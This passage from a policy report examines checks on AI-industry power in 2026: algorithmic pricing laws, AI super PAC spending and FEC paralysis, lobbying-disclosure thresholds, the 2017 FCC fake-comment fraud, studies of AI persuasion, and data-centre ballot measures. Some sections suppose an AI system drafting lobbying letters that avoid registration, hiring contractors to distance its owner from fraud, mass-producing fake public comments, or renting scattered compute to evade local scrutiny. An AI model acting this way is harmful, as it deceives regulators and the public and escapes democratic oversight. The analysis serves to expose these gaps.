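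European enforcers can act somewhat more freely against pricing algorithms than American ones. According to Mayer Brown, the European Commission's acting competition chief said in March 2026 that the Commission could pursue pricing algorithms without proving a formal agreement, because coordinated practices or exchanges of information are enough. But European law still lets a firm adapt independently to what it sees competitors doing.

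American states have passed laws of their own. By July 2025, Morgan reports, legislators had introduced 51 bills on algorithmic pricing in 24 states. New York's law, due to take effect in December 2025, bans software that collects rental information from several landlords and uses it to recommend rents. It treats landlords who knowingly follow the recommendations as if they had agreed not to compete, so a tenant doesn't have to find a separate agreement between them. RealPage sued to block the law, arguing partly that it violates the constitutional right to free speech.

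California's Assembly Bill 325 took effect in January 2026 and covers every industry. It regulates any pricing method that two or more businesses share and that uses competitors' data, private or public. A business may not use such a method as part of a conspiracy, or coerce another business into accepting the prices the method recommends. The law also makes it easier to start a case, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent decisions by the businesses.

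Both laws are better suited to RealPage than to the programs in the experiments. New York's law applies only if one service gathers information from several landlords, and California's applies only if businesses share a method. Two sellers would probably fall outside both laws if their separate programs had each learned from public prices not to undercut the other.

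## Lobbying and campaign-finance disclosure, and the AI industry's money in 2026

Disclosure rules, unlike antitrust law, apply even when nobody has done anything wrong. AI companies and their investors tested these rules in 2026, when two rival networks of donors spent more than $100 million on the midterm elections. At the time, the federal agency that enforces the reporting rules had too few members to hold a meeting.

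### From company gifts to super PACs

Most American campaign-finance laws followed a scandal. In 1904 the Democratic candidate for president, Alton Parker, claimed that corporations were giving Theodore Roosevelt money to buy influence. Roosevelt denied it, but several large companies later admitted making big contributions to the Republican campaign, according to *Money and Politics*, Corrado's history of the federal law. Roosevelt then asked Congress for reform, which led to the Tillman Act, the 1907 ban on corporate contributions. The Center for Public Integrity points out that his proposal did not cover the people who owned and ran the corporations. According to MTSU's First Amendment Encyclopedia, companies also got around the ban by continuing to give members of Congress office space, typewriters and free travel, and by keeping people on the payroll who worked only on a campaign.

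The early disclosure laws were weaker still. A 1925 act required committees active in more than one state to report every contribution of $100 or more, but it didn't require anyone to publish the reports and set no penalty for failing to file them. Officials usually destroyed the reports after two years. Donors could also keep their names out of the reports by giving slightly less than $100 to each of several committees that supported the same candidate. Corrado found that nobody was ever prosecuted for breaking the act, which remained the basic law until the 1970s.

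Congress passed a stricter law in 1971 and rewrote it in 1974, after the Watergate investigations had uncovered secret funds and illegal corporate gifts in Richard Nixon's campaign. In one deal, Nixon's administration had decided not to raise price supports for dairy farmers, but he reversed the decision after meeting industry leaders. His aides were to tell the dairymen to reaffirm a $2 million pledge to his campaign before he announced the increase. The dairymen reaffirmed it, and the money began to arrive. The 1974 law limited a donor to $1,000 per candidate per election (now $3,500) and created the Federal Election Commission (FEC) to enforce the rules.

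The courts have since removed many of the limits. In 1976 the Supreme Court allowed caps on contributions to candidates but left people free to spend without limit independently of them. In *Citizens United* (2010) it extended that freedom to corporations. Two months later the D.C. Circuit held in *SpeechNow.org* that Congress could not limit contributions to groups that only spend independently, which made super PACs possible. A company still can't give money to a candidate, but it can give $100 million to a super PAC that supports the candidate, as long as the super PAC and the candidate don't coordinate. Eight of the nine justices in *Citizens United* upheld disclosure requirements, which became the main limit on outside money.

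### Disclosure without an enforcer

In *National Republican Senatorial Committee et al. v. Federal Election Commission et al* (June 2026), the Supreme Court again relied on disclosure when it removed another limit. Six justices struck down the caps on what a political party may spend in coordination with its own candidates. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that Congress may limit campaign money only to prevent a direct exchange of money for official acts, or the appearance of one. Gratitude, access and general influence do not meet that standard. Congress therefore can't limit campaign money merely because it helps a dominant company stay dominant, the effect that most worried Zingales.

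The caps had kept donors from using a party to get around the limit on gifts to a candidate, which is $7,000 for the primary and general elections combined. Kavanaugh thought other rules could do this, including the limit itself, the rules on donations earmarked for a particular candidate, and disclosure, which he believed the internet had made much more effective. Columbia Law School Blue Sky Blog's *The Supreme Court Reaffirms Its Embrace of Political Disclosure* (2026) argues that the decision therefore matters well beyond political parties. Super PACs still may not coordinate with candidates, according to Mondaq's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Federal Limits On Coordination* (2026).

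Justice Elena Kagan objected that a donor could now give a party as much as half a million dollars to pay a candidate's bills without having to say where the money should go. Defenders of the caps also argued that illegal directions from donors are nearly impossible to prove. Kavanaugh answered that weak enforcement was due mainly to the executive branch's resources and priorities.

When he wrote this, the FEC had been unable to enforce anything for more than a year. It needs four of its six commissioners to open an investigation, impose a fine or write a rule. Trump removed one commissioner in early 2025 and three others resigned that year, which left two Democrats. CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day* (2026) reports that the agency closed 180 cases and imposed about $1 million in penalties in its last 12 months with a quorum. It has imposed no penalties since, and its backlog doubled in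 a year to 307 cases.

FEC staff still collect and publish reports, so the public can see what honest filers disclose. But a filer who lies or files nothing faces little risk of punishment for now. Adav Noti, a former FEC lawyer who runs the Campaign Legal Center, told CBS News that campaigns were testing the limits more than they otherwise would. His group filed a complaint after Trump described the funds of a super PAC that supports him as "my money that I control". The super PAC denies any impropriety, and the commission cannot investigate the complaint.

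On 1 December 2026 a Senate committee approved two Republican nominees to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), who would restore its quorum if the full Senate confirms them. This may come too late for many complaints. *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that nearly a third of the waiting cases are close to the five-year time limit.

### Two networks with AI money

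Leading the Future started in August 2025. It copied Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry, which had shown in 2024 that an industry could raise a large fund, punish its critics and reward its friends in both parties. Leading the Future wants a single national framework for AI. Its opponents take this to mean stopping states from enforcing their own AI laws. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, lead Public First, which started some months later to oppose it. Public First wants AI developers to disclose more about their most advanced systems and states to keep their powers.

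| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Best-known donors | Greg and Anna Brockman, Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz | Anthropic, Dario Amodei |
| Money raised | $125 million in 2025, $25 million in early 2026 | $80 million |
| Spent on the midterms | at least $54 million | more than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress, early count | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

Greg Brockman is OpenAI's president, and Andreessen and Horowitz run a venture capital firm that invests heavily in AI. Fox News (2026) reported Leading the Future's fundraising, and Scripps News (2026) reported Public First's. About half of Public First's money came from Anthropic. The spending and election figures are from NDTV Profit (2026), published in the week of the election. Public First supplied the figure for its own spending.

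AI companies and investors were therefore on both sides, and each side had commercial interests as well as principles. The sums were large for a single issue but small for the election as a whole. Elon Musk alone spent more than $445 million, and Fairshake spent $166 million.

### The contest over Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a Democrat in the New York State Assembly, wrote the RAISE Act, one of the first AI safety laws to pass a state legislature. When he ran for an open House seat in Manhattan, Leading the Future made him its first target. Its network spent about $8.2 million against him, and Public First's network spent about $13.2 million supporting him, according to HR NEWS (2026). NDTV Profit puts the spending for him at $15 million. On 23 June he lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher, another Assembly member. With 85 per cent of the vote counted, Lasher had 39.1 per cent and Bores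 had 35 per cent.

Leading the Future could claim a victory, but it's hard to say how much its money contributed. Bores had more AI money on his side than against him. Lasher had the support of the governor, the retiring congressman and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg, and a super PAC that Bloomberg backed spent $10 million on him. Some observers thought the attacks helped Bores, because he could run as the candidate the AI industry feared. The margin was small enough that the money or any one of the endorsements could have decided the race.

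Leading the Future may also have meant the attack as a warning to other politicians. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, thought the group wanted to frighten lawmakers away from regulating AI at all. A legislator considering a bill like Bores's would have noticed that it could attract $8 million in opposition spending.

### Safe seats and close races

By the early count, 85 per cent of Leading the Future's candidates won seats in Congress, compared with 59 per cent of Public First's. Two races were still undecided, including Mississippi's Senate race, where Leading the Future supported the Republican. These win rates are better evidence of how the groups chose candidates than of what their money achieved.

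Leading the Future mostly backed people who were likely to win anyway. In May it supported Julia Letlow in Louisiana and Kevin Hern in Oklahoma, both front-runners in their Senate primaries with Trump's endorsement. In Texas it spent $1.4 million on four Republicans who all won their House primaries or reached a runoff, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*. In a district that always elects the same party, the primary effectively decides who wins the seat, so the money may have made a difference there, but the November result is little evidence of whether it did.

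The news organisation The Intercept analysed FEC records in late October and found that the networks of Leading the Future and Public First had spent $50.7 million on primaries. Only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. By 26 October Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and Public First had spent $1.1 million. About $2.3 million of Leading the Future's general-election spending was in competitive races, and its network still had $34 million in cash.

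Most of the candidates Leading the Future backed in competitive races lost, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Its biggest loss was Senator Darline Graham, a Republican who got 46.5 per cent of the vote in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Reports of the network's spending on her range from $2 million to $4.8 million, probably because they count different committees. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*, give the highest figure and attribute the spending to Building the Future, a new super PAC with close links to Leading the Future. Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Aaron Flint in Montana, House candidates who each had more than $500,000 in support from the network, also lost. In April, Fox News had called Flint's district reliably Republican.

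All three were Republicans in a year when Democrats won nearly everywhere, so their losses don't prove that AI money hurt them. The losses do suggest that a few million dollars couldn't protect a candidate from the national mood, which included anger about data centres.

Public First took more risks. Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina narrowly won her primary with more than $1.6 million in support from the group. It also supported Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who had both written state AI laws and who went on to win seats in the House. Electing a few people who already want to regulate AI may matter more to Public First than winning a large share of the races it enters.

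### What the filings showed

A New Yorker who received a leaflet against Bores would have seen the name Think Big, which doesn't suggest a link to AI. Scripps News used FEC records to trace most of Think Big's money to Leading the Future, and from there to Brockman, Andreessen and Horowitz. Think Big spends on Democratic candidates, and its sister committee, American Mission, spends on Republicans. Without the filings, voters would have struggled to find out that both belong to the same network.

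The records also make it possible to check the network's claims about itself. It said it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but its main committee's filing listed only $50.3 million raised directly. The rest may have gone to other parts of the network, or donors may have pledged it but not yet paid.

Some of the money stays private because each network includes a nonprofit. Leading the Future's nonprofit, Build American AI, can pay for "issue ads", which promote a policy without asking for votes, and it doesn't have to name its donors. Public First's nonprofit took millions of dollars from Anthropic on condition that it not use the money on elections. Outsiders would find it hard to verify that the nonprofit has met this condition. Even if it has, a gift that covers other costs can free money from other donors for campaigning.

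The timing of reports creates another gap in disclosure. CBS News reports that groups with undisclosed donors handled hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026. Some of them were "pop-up" super PACs, which start up and spend their money only shortly before a vote. The last regular report before a general election covers the period up to 20 days before the vote. A super PAC that first raises money after that has to report its advertising quickly, but can wait until about a month after the election to name its donors.

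### The donors who withdrew

Publicity had its clearest effect on the donors. Brockman had planned to give Leading the Future another $25 million, but he backed out in September 2026 after strong objections from OpenAI employees, who were angry about the campaign against Bores. In mid-October Ron Conway, the super PAC's only named Democratic donor, said through a spokesman that he would not give again. He started a separate effort to improve relations between Silicon Valley and the Democrats.

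The employees could object because they knew who was paying. No court or agency had to act, and the first withdrawal came about three months after the primary and 13 months after the launch, far quicker than any of the antitrust cases. But this pressure worked on people who cared what their colleagues and political friends thought of them. It also left most of the network's power in place, since the super PAC kept the money Brockman and Conway had already given and still had millions to spend.

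### What counts as a lobbyist

Lobbyists report under a different law, the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995. It replaced a 1946 act that required lobbyists to register but that most of them ignored. In 1991 congressional auditors found that almost 10,000 of the 13,500 people and organisations in a directory of Washington lobbyists had not registered. The 1995 act has clearer tests for who must register.

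Under this act, a lobbyist is someone whom a client pays for work that includes more than one lobbying contact, such as a call or an email to a member of Congress about a bill, and who spends at least 20 per cent of their working time for that client on lobbying over three months. Research and drafting count towards this 20 per cent if they support a contact. An organisation that lobbies for itself has to register only if it employs at least one such person and spends more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. Its reports list its lobbyists, its spending, the issues they lobbied on, and the chambers of Congress and agencies they contacted, but not which officials they spoke to or how often.

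These tests made sense when influencing Congress took a lot of human time, but software could do most of the research and drafting. A full-time employee works about 520 hours in a quarter, so the 20 per cent threshold is 104 hours. If an AI system drafted letters to Congress and the employee spent three minutes checking and sending each one, the employee could send 2,000 in 100 hours without legally becoming a lobbyist. That is nearly four letters for every member of Congress. If nobody else at the organisation met the tests, it wouldn't have to register.

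If the system sent the letters without human review, there might be no lobbyist to name, because the act refers to individuals, which presumably excludes software. The largest AI companies would still appear in the register because they employ human lobbyists, and their spending totals should include what they pay for software. But if the software is cheap, those totals would understate the scale of the effort. A new organisation with no human lobbyists could be missing from the register entirely, even if it ran a separate campaign for each legislator, as 80,000 Hours describes.

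The act doesn't cover appeals urging the public to write to Congress. It also exempts submissions responding to an agency's formal request for public comment, and companies have already abused these consultations on a large scale.

### The fake comments of 2017

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, asked for public comment on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. It received more than 22 million comments. The New York Attorney General later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

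Both sides of the net neutrality debate benefited from fake comments. The country's largest broadband companies paid for a campaign against net neutrality that produced more than 8.5 million fake comments, most in the names of real people who had not agreed to send them. The campaign hired marketing firms to collect supporters' names, often by offering gift cards or entries in a prize draw. Several of the firms made up the consent or copied names and addresses they already had. The campaign spent $4.2 million on the comments, or about 50 cents each. A 19-year-old college student in California used automated software to submit more than 7.7 million comments in favour of net neutrality under invented names.

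The FCC voted for repeal in December 2017. The Attorney General began investigating that year, but her office did not publish its findings until May 2021, when three of the marketing firms agreed to pay more than $4 million in penalties. Three more firms settled in 2023. These penalties came too late to affect the decision. The investigators also found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud, so those companies faced no penalty even though they had paid for the campaign. An AI system that chose its own contractors could distance its owner even further from this kind of fraud.

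In 2017 the volume and repetition of the comments made people suspicious fairly early. A language model could write millions of unique comments with plausible local details for much less than 50 cents each, and an agency would probably find such a campaign harder to notice. Investigators could still trace payments and computer records, but doing so took years in the 2017 case.

### Persuasion by AI

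A group with capable AI might not need to invent supporters if it could persuade real ones. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters. The systems were also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donations matter more here, because people in experiments often report changes of opinion that they don't have to act on.

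An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), examined why some systems persuade better than others. Almost 77,000 people in Britain discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models. Additional training in persuasion made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27 per cent more persuasive. Tailoring the arguments to the individual made less difference. The most effective methods got models to present a lot of information but also made them less accurate.

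Results like these may overstate what a campaign could do, since the participants had agreed to a conversation and most voters would ignore a political chatbot. But many organisations could do the additional training. Campaign reports would also be a poor measure of persuasion, because they record dollars and a chatbot conversation costs very little. In July 2026 two members of Congress, one from each party, asked the FEC to help stop chatbots from giving voters false information about the midterms. One of its remaining commissioners answered that the agency "cannot proceed".

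### Does disclosure change votes or policy?

There is reasonable evidence that voters use information about who is paying. The political scientist Arthur Lupia studied a 1988 California vote on five competing insurance reform proposals. He found that people who knew little about the proposals, but knew which ones the insurance industry supported, voted much like people who knew a lot. In a 2013 survey experiment by Conor Dowling and Amber Wichowsky, an attack advertisement did less damage to a candidate when people learned who had funded it.

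Both findings depend on voters getting the information, which most people do not look up. The Bores race was close to an ideal test of disclosure, because reporters covered the donors heavily and the candidate talked about them constantly. He still lost, though he might have lost by more if voters had not known about the donors.

The effect on policy is harder to measure. Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida, received more than $2 million in support from Leading the Future and then came out in favour of state AI regulation. Ben McAdams of Utah, another of its main beneficiaries, wants federal "guardrails". Perhaps both were responding to voters who had turned against the industry. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to fear those voters more than they fear pro-AI spending. But public opinion on AI was getting worse anyway, and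 disclosure may have had little to do with it.

Disclosure can also help the spender. Leading the Future announced early that it had $140 million committed, because a fund meant to frighten politicians works only if they know about it. An official filing makes the threat more believable.

The donors may get much of what they want even if no politician feels grateful to them. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, pointed out after the election that AI regulation can't pass without 60 votes in the Senate. A group that wants to block a law therefore needs only 41 senators who won't advance it, and some of them may just want to avoid ending up like Alex Bores.

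## The vote against data centres in 2026

AI companies run their models in data centres, large buildings full of computers that use a lot of electricity and often water for cooling. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres and favoured restriction in 40 of them. Unlike an antitrust case, the votes did not require proof that a company had broken the law. Opposition had also grown from local disputes into a national issue in about a year, much faster than any of the antitrust cases moved. However, many of the measures were narrow, temporary or only advisory.

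### From local disputes to a national issue

According to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), much of the movement has its roots in Memphis, Tennessee, where Black-led groups challenged the pollution from a data centre owned by Elon Musk's company xAI and the lack of public oversight. In a national survey from August 2026, published by Talking Points Memo (2026), 65 per cent of adults opposed having a data centre in their community. Asked for reasons, 28 per cent of respondents mentioned the environment, including local water supplies, 15 per cent noise and other damage to quality of life, and 10 per cent utility bills. Only 13 per cent expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry.

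Secrecy added to the anger. In Broadband Breakfast's *Midterm Voters Sent Data Centers a Message* (2026), Alex Roark, a former federal communications official, says many data centres arrived "behind non-disclosure agreements with zero community input". A local official who had signed such an agreement might have been barred from telling residents which company wanted to build, or how much power and water the site would need.

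Data centres first became an issue in state elections in November 2025, when Democrats won the governorships of Virginia and New Jersey and seats on the Georgia commission that regulates utilities. *The under-the-radar factor that helped Democrats win* (Goldman, 2025) suggested that they could become unexpectedly important in the midterms. By May 2026, seven in ten Americans opposed a data centre in their area, according to a Gallup poll. That month Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, signed a law meant to protect electricity customers, the environment and local communities from the largest data centres.

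Stuart Adams, the longest-serving Senate president in Utah's history, lost his Republican primary in June, apparently over data centres. He had championed Stratos, a proposed AI campus north of the Great Salt Lake that would use up to 9 gigawatts, more than a tenth of the Texas grid's record peak demand. Adams also chaired a state body that approved early plans for the project and could override county zoning. He lost by 43 per cent to 34, and two county commissioners who had backed Stratos lost as well.

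Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, said in 2025 that his state would be the "epicenter of AI development". In August 2026 he announced that Texas would stop issuing new permits for data centres. Later that month, Levy (2026) reported in *Here's all the ways that data center controversies have transformed the midterm* that local opposition had changed the national campaign.

Most of the early restrictions came from local governments. More than 500 jurisdictions had approved moratoriums or bans before the midterms, according to Truthout (2026), a left-wing news outlet that supports the opposition to data centres. If that figure is roughly right, the ballot measures were a small part of the local reaction.

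### The case for building

Developers promise jobs, investment, new infrastructure and property tax revenue (Trapnell, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, 2026). The public accepts some of this. In polling earlier in the year, more people thought a data centre would help local tax revenue than thought it would hurt (CBS News, *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*, 2026). Rob Gramlich, a consultant who studies power markets, told Broadband Breakfast that data centres were "one of 20 things" raising utility bills and were "kind of getting blamed right now". Another of those things is the cost of replacing grid equipment that is about 70 years old.

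President Trump also argues for data centres on national grounds, saying he wants the United States to be the "AI capital of the world" and to stay ahead of China. He has said that communities that reject them will become "backwards and poor". Days before the election he urged AI companies to pay affected communities a "dividend". He claimed that such deals had made very unpopular projects extremely popular, but gave no example.

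A dividend may still have some merit. Steve Haro, who runs a government affairs firm, suggests paying each neighbour $300 a year towards utility bills, much as Alaska sends its residents a yearly share of the state's oil wealth. The payments would help with costs but do nothing about noise or scarce water. Communities also have reason to doubt a developer's promises, since Gramlich estimates that about half of all data centre developers have never built one.

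### What the 41 measures did

The side favouring restrictions on data centres won 40 of 41 votes, in some cases by defeating measures that asked voters to approve or welcome data centres. Many reports wrongly say that 40 of 41 restrictive measures passed. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), written for the election reference site Ballotpedia, gives the most detailed count.

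| Question on the ballot | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | Passed |
| Ban with narrow exceptions, or on large data centres only | 12 | Passed |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Passed |
| Zoning rules, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 | Passed |
| Non-binding statement against data centres | 2 | Passed |
| Non-binding statement in favour | 7 | Failed |
| Rezoning or another step towards building | 6 | Failed |
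| Review of certain developments, including data centres | 1 | Failed |

Voters passed 27 of 28 restrictive measures and rejected all 13 that favoured data centres. The one restrictive measure that failed would have added a review requirement in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people.

Other counts differ. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) gives an early figure of at least 33 victories for the restrictive side. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026), published the day after the vote, reports that the industry won two measures. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) gives 44 restrictive measures, a number it attributes to Redbud Consulting. The firm's tracker, *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), uses its own rules for which questions count as being about data centres,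 which may explain the difference. Truthout mentions 13 states, but Ballotpedia's list covers ten.

The margins were often large. About 82 per cent of voters in Alhambra, California, and 77 per cent in Edgewater, Florida, approved bans. In Trenton, Ohio, neighbours began collecting signatures after plans for a data centre surfaced in 2025. About a year later, 80 per cent of voters backed a ban on any data centre drawing more than 25 megawatts. Citizens rather than officials started more than half of the measures. A campaign group, Data Center Resistance, claims that technology companies and their allies outspent the local campaigns by about 100 to 1.

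Ohio voted on 21 of the 41 measures. The bans there apply only to individual municipalities, although Talking Points Memo refers to an "outright ban on data center construction in Ohio". Illinois voted on seven measures, all of them non-binding, including one in Joliet where nearly 80 per cent of voters took the restrictive side.

### What voters told the pollsters

Most Americans had no data centre measure on their ballot, so exit polls are better evidence of national opinion. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23 per cent of voters in NBC News' poll called AI and data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress, and another 33 per cent called them a "major" factor. In the same poll, 76 per cent said they would oppose a new data centre in their community.

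But AI and data centres came last among the five issues NBC asked about. About 90 per cent of voters gave the same weight to government corruption and 89 per cent to the cost of living, compared with 56 per cent for AI and data centres. In an NBC poll in October, only 3 per cent had named AI data centres as the country's most important issue.

CBS News also found majorities against a local data centre in every state with a closely fought Senate race. Most Republicans were opposed too, but still voted mainly for Republican candidates. Scripps News' *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats’ midterm victory* reports that 88 per cent of people who voted for a Democrat for the House would oppose a data centre nearby, but fewer than three in ten called the issue crucial. About half of these voters thought neither party could handle AI well.

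Reason argues that polls like these understate the issue, because people who worry about data centres mostly fear higher electricity prices and may have named the cost of living instead. That is plausible, but it makes the effect of data centres very hard to separate from general anger about prices.

### Did the backlash decide any races?

Ohio and Texas are the usual examples. In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown called Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers" and beat him in a state that Trump had carried three times. In an internal memo, the Republicans' Senate campaign committee had called data centres "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck" and warned that politicians elsewhere would avoid the industry if he lost and data centres got the blame. The warning sounds partly like an appeal to the industry for help.

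In Texas Gina Hinojosa, the Democratic candidate for governor, promised to halt data centre approvals until the legislature had passed protections. Governor Abbott and the state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, who was running for an open Senate seat, both turned against data centres during the campaign. Hinojosa said Abbott's permit pause was a pause "in name only". She beat Abbott, and on the same day the Democrat James Talarico beat Paxton.

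The vote counts in ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026) give a rough idea of how many votes data centres would have had to change to decide each race. Brown won by about 223,000 votes, 50 per cent to 45. Husted would have won if some 112,000 of Brown's voters, or about one in 40 of all voters, had chosen him instead. Talarico won by about 1.2 million votes, 55 per cent to 43, so Paxton would have needed about 605,000 of Talarico's voters, or one in 16 of all voters. Data centres could plausibly have decided the Ohio race, but that is much harder to believe of the Texas Senate race.

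Both results were also part of a national swing against the president's party. In the AP Voter Poll, about four in ten voters said they wanted to express opposition to Trump with their vote for Congress (Boston 25 News, *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms*, 2026). Pollsters at CBS News (2026) called the election "clearly a referendum" on him. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology policy group Chamber of Progress, dismisses talk of a data centre election as "wish-casting".

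The August survey in Talking Points Memo is some evidence against him. Opponents of data centres preferred the Democratic candidate for the House by 48 per cent to 25, and opposition was still correlated with support for Democrats after the researchers allowed for party, ideology and demographic differences. But the survey can't show whether the opposition or the support came first, and some people may have turned against data centres because Trump promoted them. The advocacy group Climate Power released an exit poll in which Democrats had a 21-point advantage on the issue among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). But a party can lead on an issue without winning many votes because of it.

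Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) points out that 13 of the first 15 House Republicans known to have lost had records favourable to AI. This proves little without the same figure for Republicans who kept similar seats, since support for data centres was common in the party. Democrats who made data centres prominent in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. Reason magazine suggests that so many Republicans had also turned against data centres that the issue no longer set Democrats apart. Campaigns may also have run these advertisements mostly in difficult races.

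Abbott and Paxton both changed position and still lost. Brendan Steinhauser, a former Republican campaign manager who now runs an AI safety group, thinks Abbott might have done better if he had acted earlier and more firmly, but he said the margin made it hard to believe Abbott would have won.

The better evidence comes from Utah. Adams lost to another Republican five months before the midterms, so a swing towards Democrats can't explain his defeat. Other things may have contributed, but he had won easily before and had become the public face of one unpopular project.

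### What the votes have stopped so far

A company that already has permission to build may lose little. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), written for developers and investors, notes that state law often protects existing approvals and "vested rights", meaning a new rule can't stop a project that has gone far enough under the old one. Many measures also apply only to data centres above a certain size, or only for a limited time, such as 180 days.

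A size limit can still be severe. A campus like Stratos would use 360 times the common limit of 25 megawatts, which is roughly the consumption of 20,000 American homes. One measure in Kansas imposes a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it. But a developer can usually look for a site in the next county.

New restrictions could slow the industry's growth while strengthening companies that already own data centres. If fewer competitors can build, owners can charge higher rents. The National Law Review article reports early signs that sites with permits and electricity are becoming more valuable.

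Pricing rules may restrain construction more than the ballot measures have. By March 2026, 36 states had adopted or were considering special tariffs that make the largest electricity users pay the costs they add to the grid. After the utility AEP Ohio introduced one, it cut its forecast of demand from such customers from 30 gigawatts to 13. Some of the drop probably came from speculative projects that nobody would have built even without the tariff. In Texas, developers have asked for about 200 gigawatts, more than twice the record peak on the state's grid, so many of those projects will not be built either.

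The Texas pause shows that announcing a restriction does not guarantee its enforcement. After Abbott announced the pause, the advocacy group Public Citizen found that the state was still issuing some permits through an automatic system, which the state then shut down. Officials fixed the problem because an outside group was checking, and the group could check because building a data centre requires permits.

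Hinojosa's promise goes further, and the new governors of Ohio and Georgia, Amy Acton and Keisha Lance Bottoms, have also endorsed moratoriums. None of the three had taken office by the end of November, and a statewide moratorium may need the support of legislators who want the investment.

Some companies changed their behaviour without waiting for a law. Google said it would stop asking officials to sign non-disclosure agreements, and Amazon promised to disclose more about its water use and to improve its backup generators. OpenAI began calling its data centres "compute campuses", a change of name that does not affect the people living near them.

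### What Congress did next

The first major federal response, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, would make new data centres of 20 megawatts or more pay the full added cost of the power and wires that serve them. It could also help companies build data centres, because it would set deadlines for environmental reviews of energy projects and cut the time allowed for challenging a federal permit in court from as much as six years to 150 days.

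On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to begin debate on the energy permitting bill. The Straits Times' *US Senate advances energy permitting Bill opposed by some Democrats, tribes* reports that labour unions and energy companies supported the bill, while Native American and environmental groups opposed it. Its Democratic sponsors argued that it would soon reduce electricity costs and that Congress could pass stronger environmental laws later. Common Dreams' *21 Senate Democrats Join GOP to End Debate* reports that 21 members of the Democratic caucus helped end the debate a week later. In that report, an environmental campaigner accuses the bill's supporters of betraying people who had voted to rein in data centres.

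The Senate had approved the bill by 20 November (ABC News, *Senate approves bill to speed up permitting reviews*, 2026). It still needed to pass the House, where the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, opposed it as written (Henderson, *Senate Advances Permitting Reform Bill In 73 To 25 Vote*, 2026). Many opponents wanted to wait until January, when Democrats would control both chambers.

A Democratic majority will not be enough to pass a stricter law, because Democrats will still lack the 60 Senate votes that most bills need. In September the House voted 417 to 3 for a narrower bill on data centres' power costs, but it failed in the Senate with 57 votes. Trump could also veto a bill he thought would slow construction.

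Congressional committees can investigate without 60 votes. Senator Ed Markey told Miller and colleagues that technology executives would "need to plant new forests for all of the subpoenas we'll be printing". Greg Casar, chair of the House progressive caucus, wants AI companies' chief executives to testify. Hearings can't force a company to stop building, but they may reveal contracts and plans that residents could not see before.

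### Why buildings and not software

Voters can oppose a data centre more easily than they can oppose AI software, because a data centre needs local permission before it opens. People who live near one can see it, hear its cooling fans and read about its water use, and they may blame it for higher utility bills even when other costs are partly responsible. They can put pressure on the councillors who grant permission, or vote them out, and a town can refuse a data centre without settling any argument about AI. A chatbot needs no local permit, so an office worker who fears losing her job to one cannot oppose it in this way.

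Data centres also gave people with wider worries about AI something to vote against. In the CBS exit poll, most voters thought AI did more harm than good, and those voters opposed a local data centre. Voters who expected AI to help society were more open to one. Roark thinks the real complaint is that a few people are gaining too much power over everyone else's lives, and he says data centres make this abstract worry physical.

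He may be right about some voters, but the August survey suggests that most objections were to the buildings themselves. If so, a quiet data centre that supplied its own power and used little water might provoke much less opposition, however powerful its owner became. The populist farmers of the late nineteenth century also began by opposing something they could see, the railways that carried their grain, and their movement did not reach Standard Oil for decades.

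This reaction would be a weak check on an actor that rents its computing. Such an actor needs no building permit, because the data centre's owner already has one. It could use a small part of several sites, and the neighbours would have no reason to know it was there. If one town blocked an expansion, the actor could rent in another town or country.

Restrictions across many states could still raise the price of computing for everyone who rents it. That would hurt a university or a small company more than a rich tenant, which could outbid them for the remaining capacity. Residents who discovered what such a tenant was doing could press the data centre's owner to end the tenant's contract, but they would first have to identify it among the building's customers.

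## Sanctions on Rusal and on Tornado Cash

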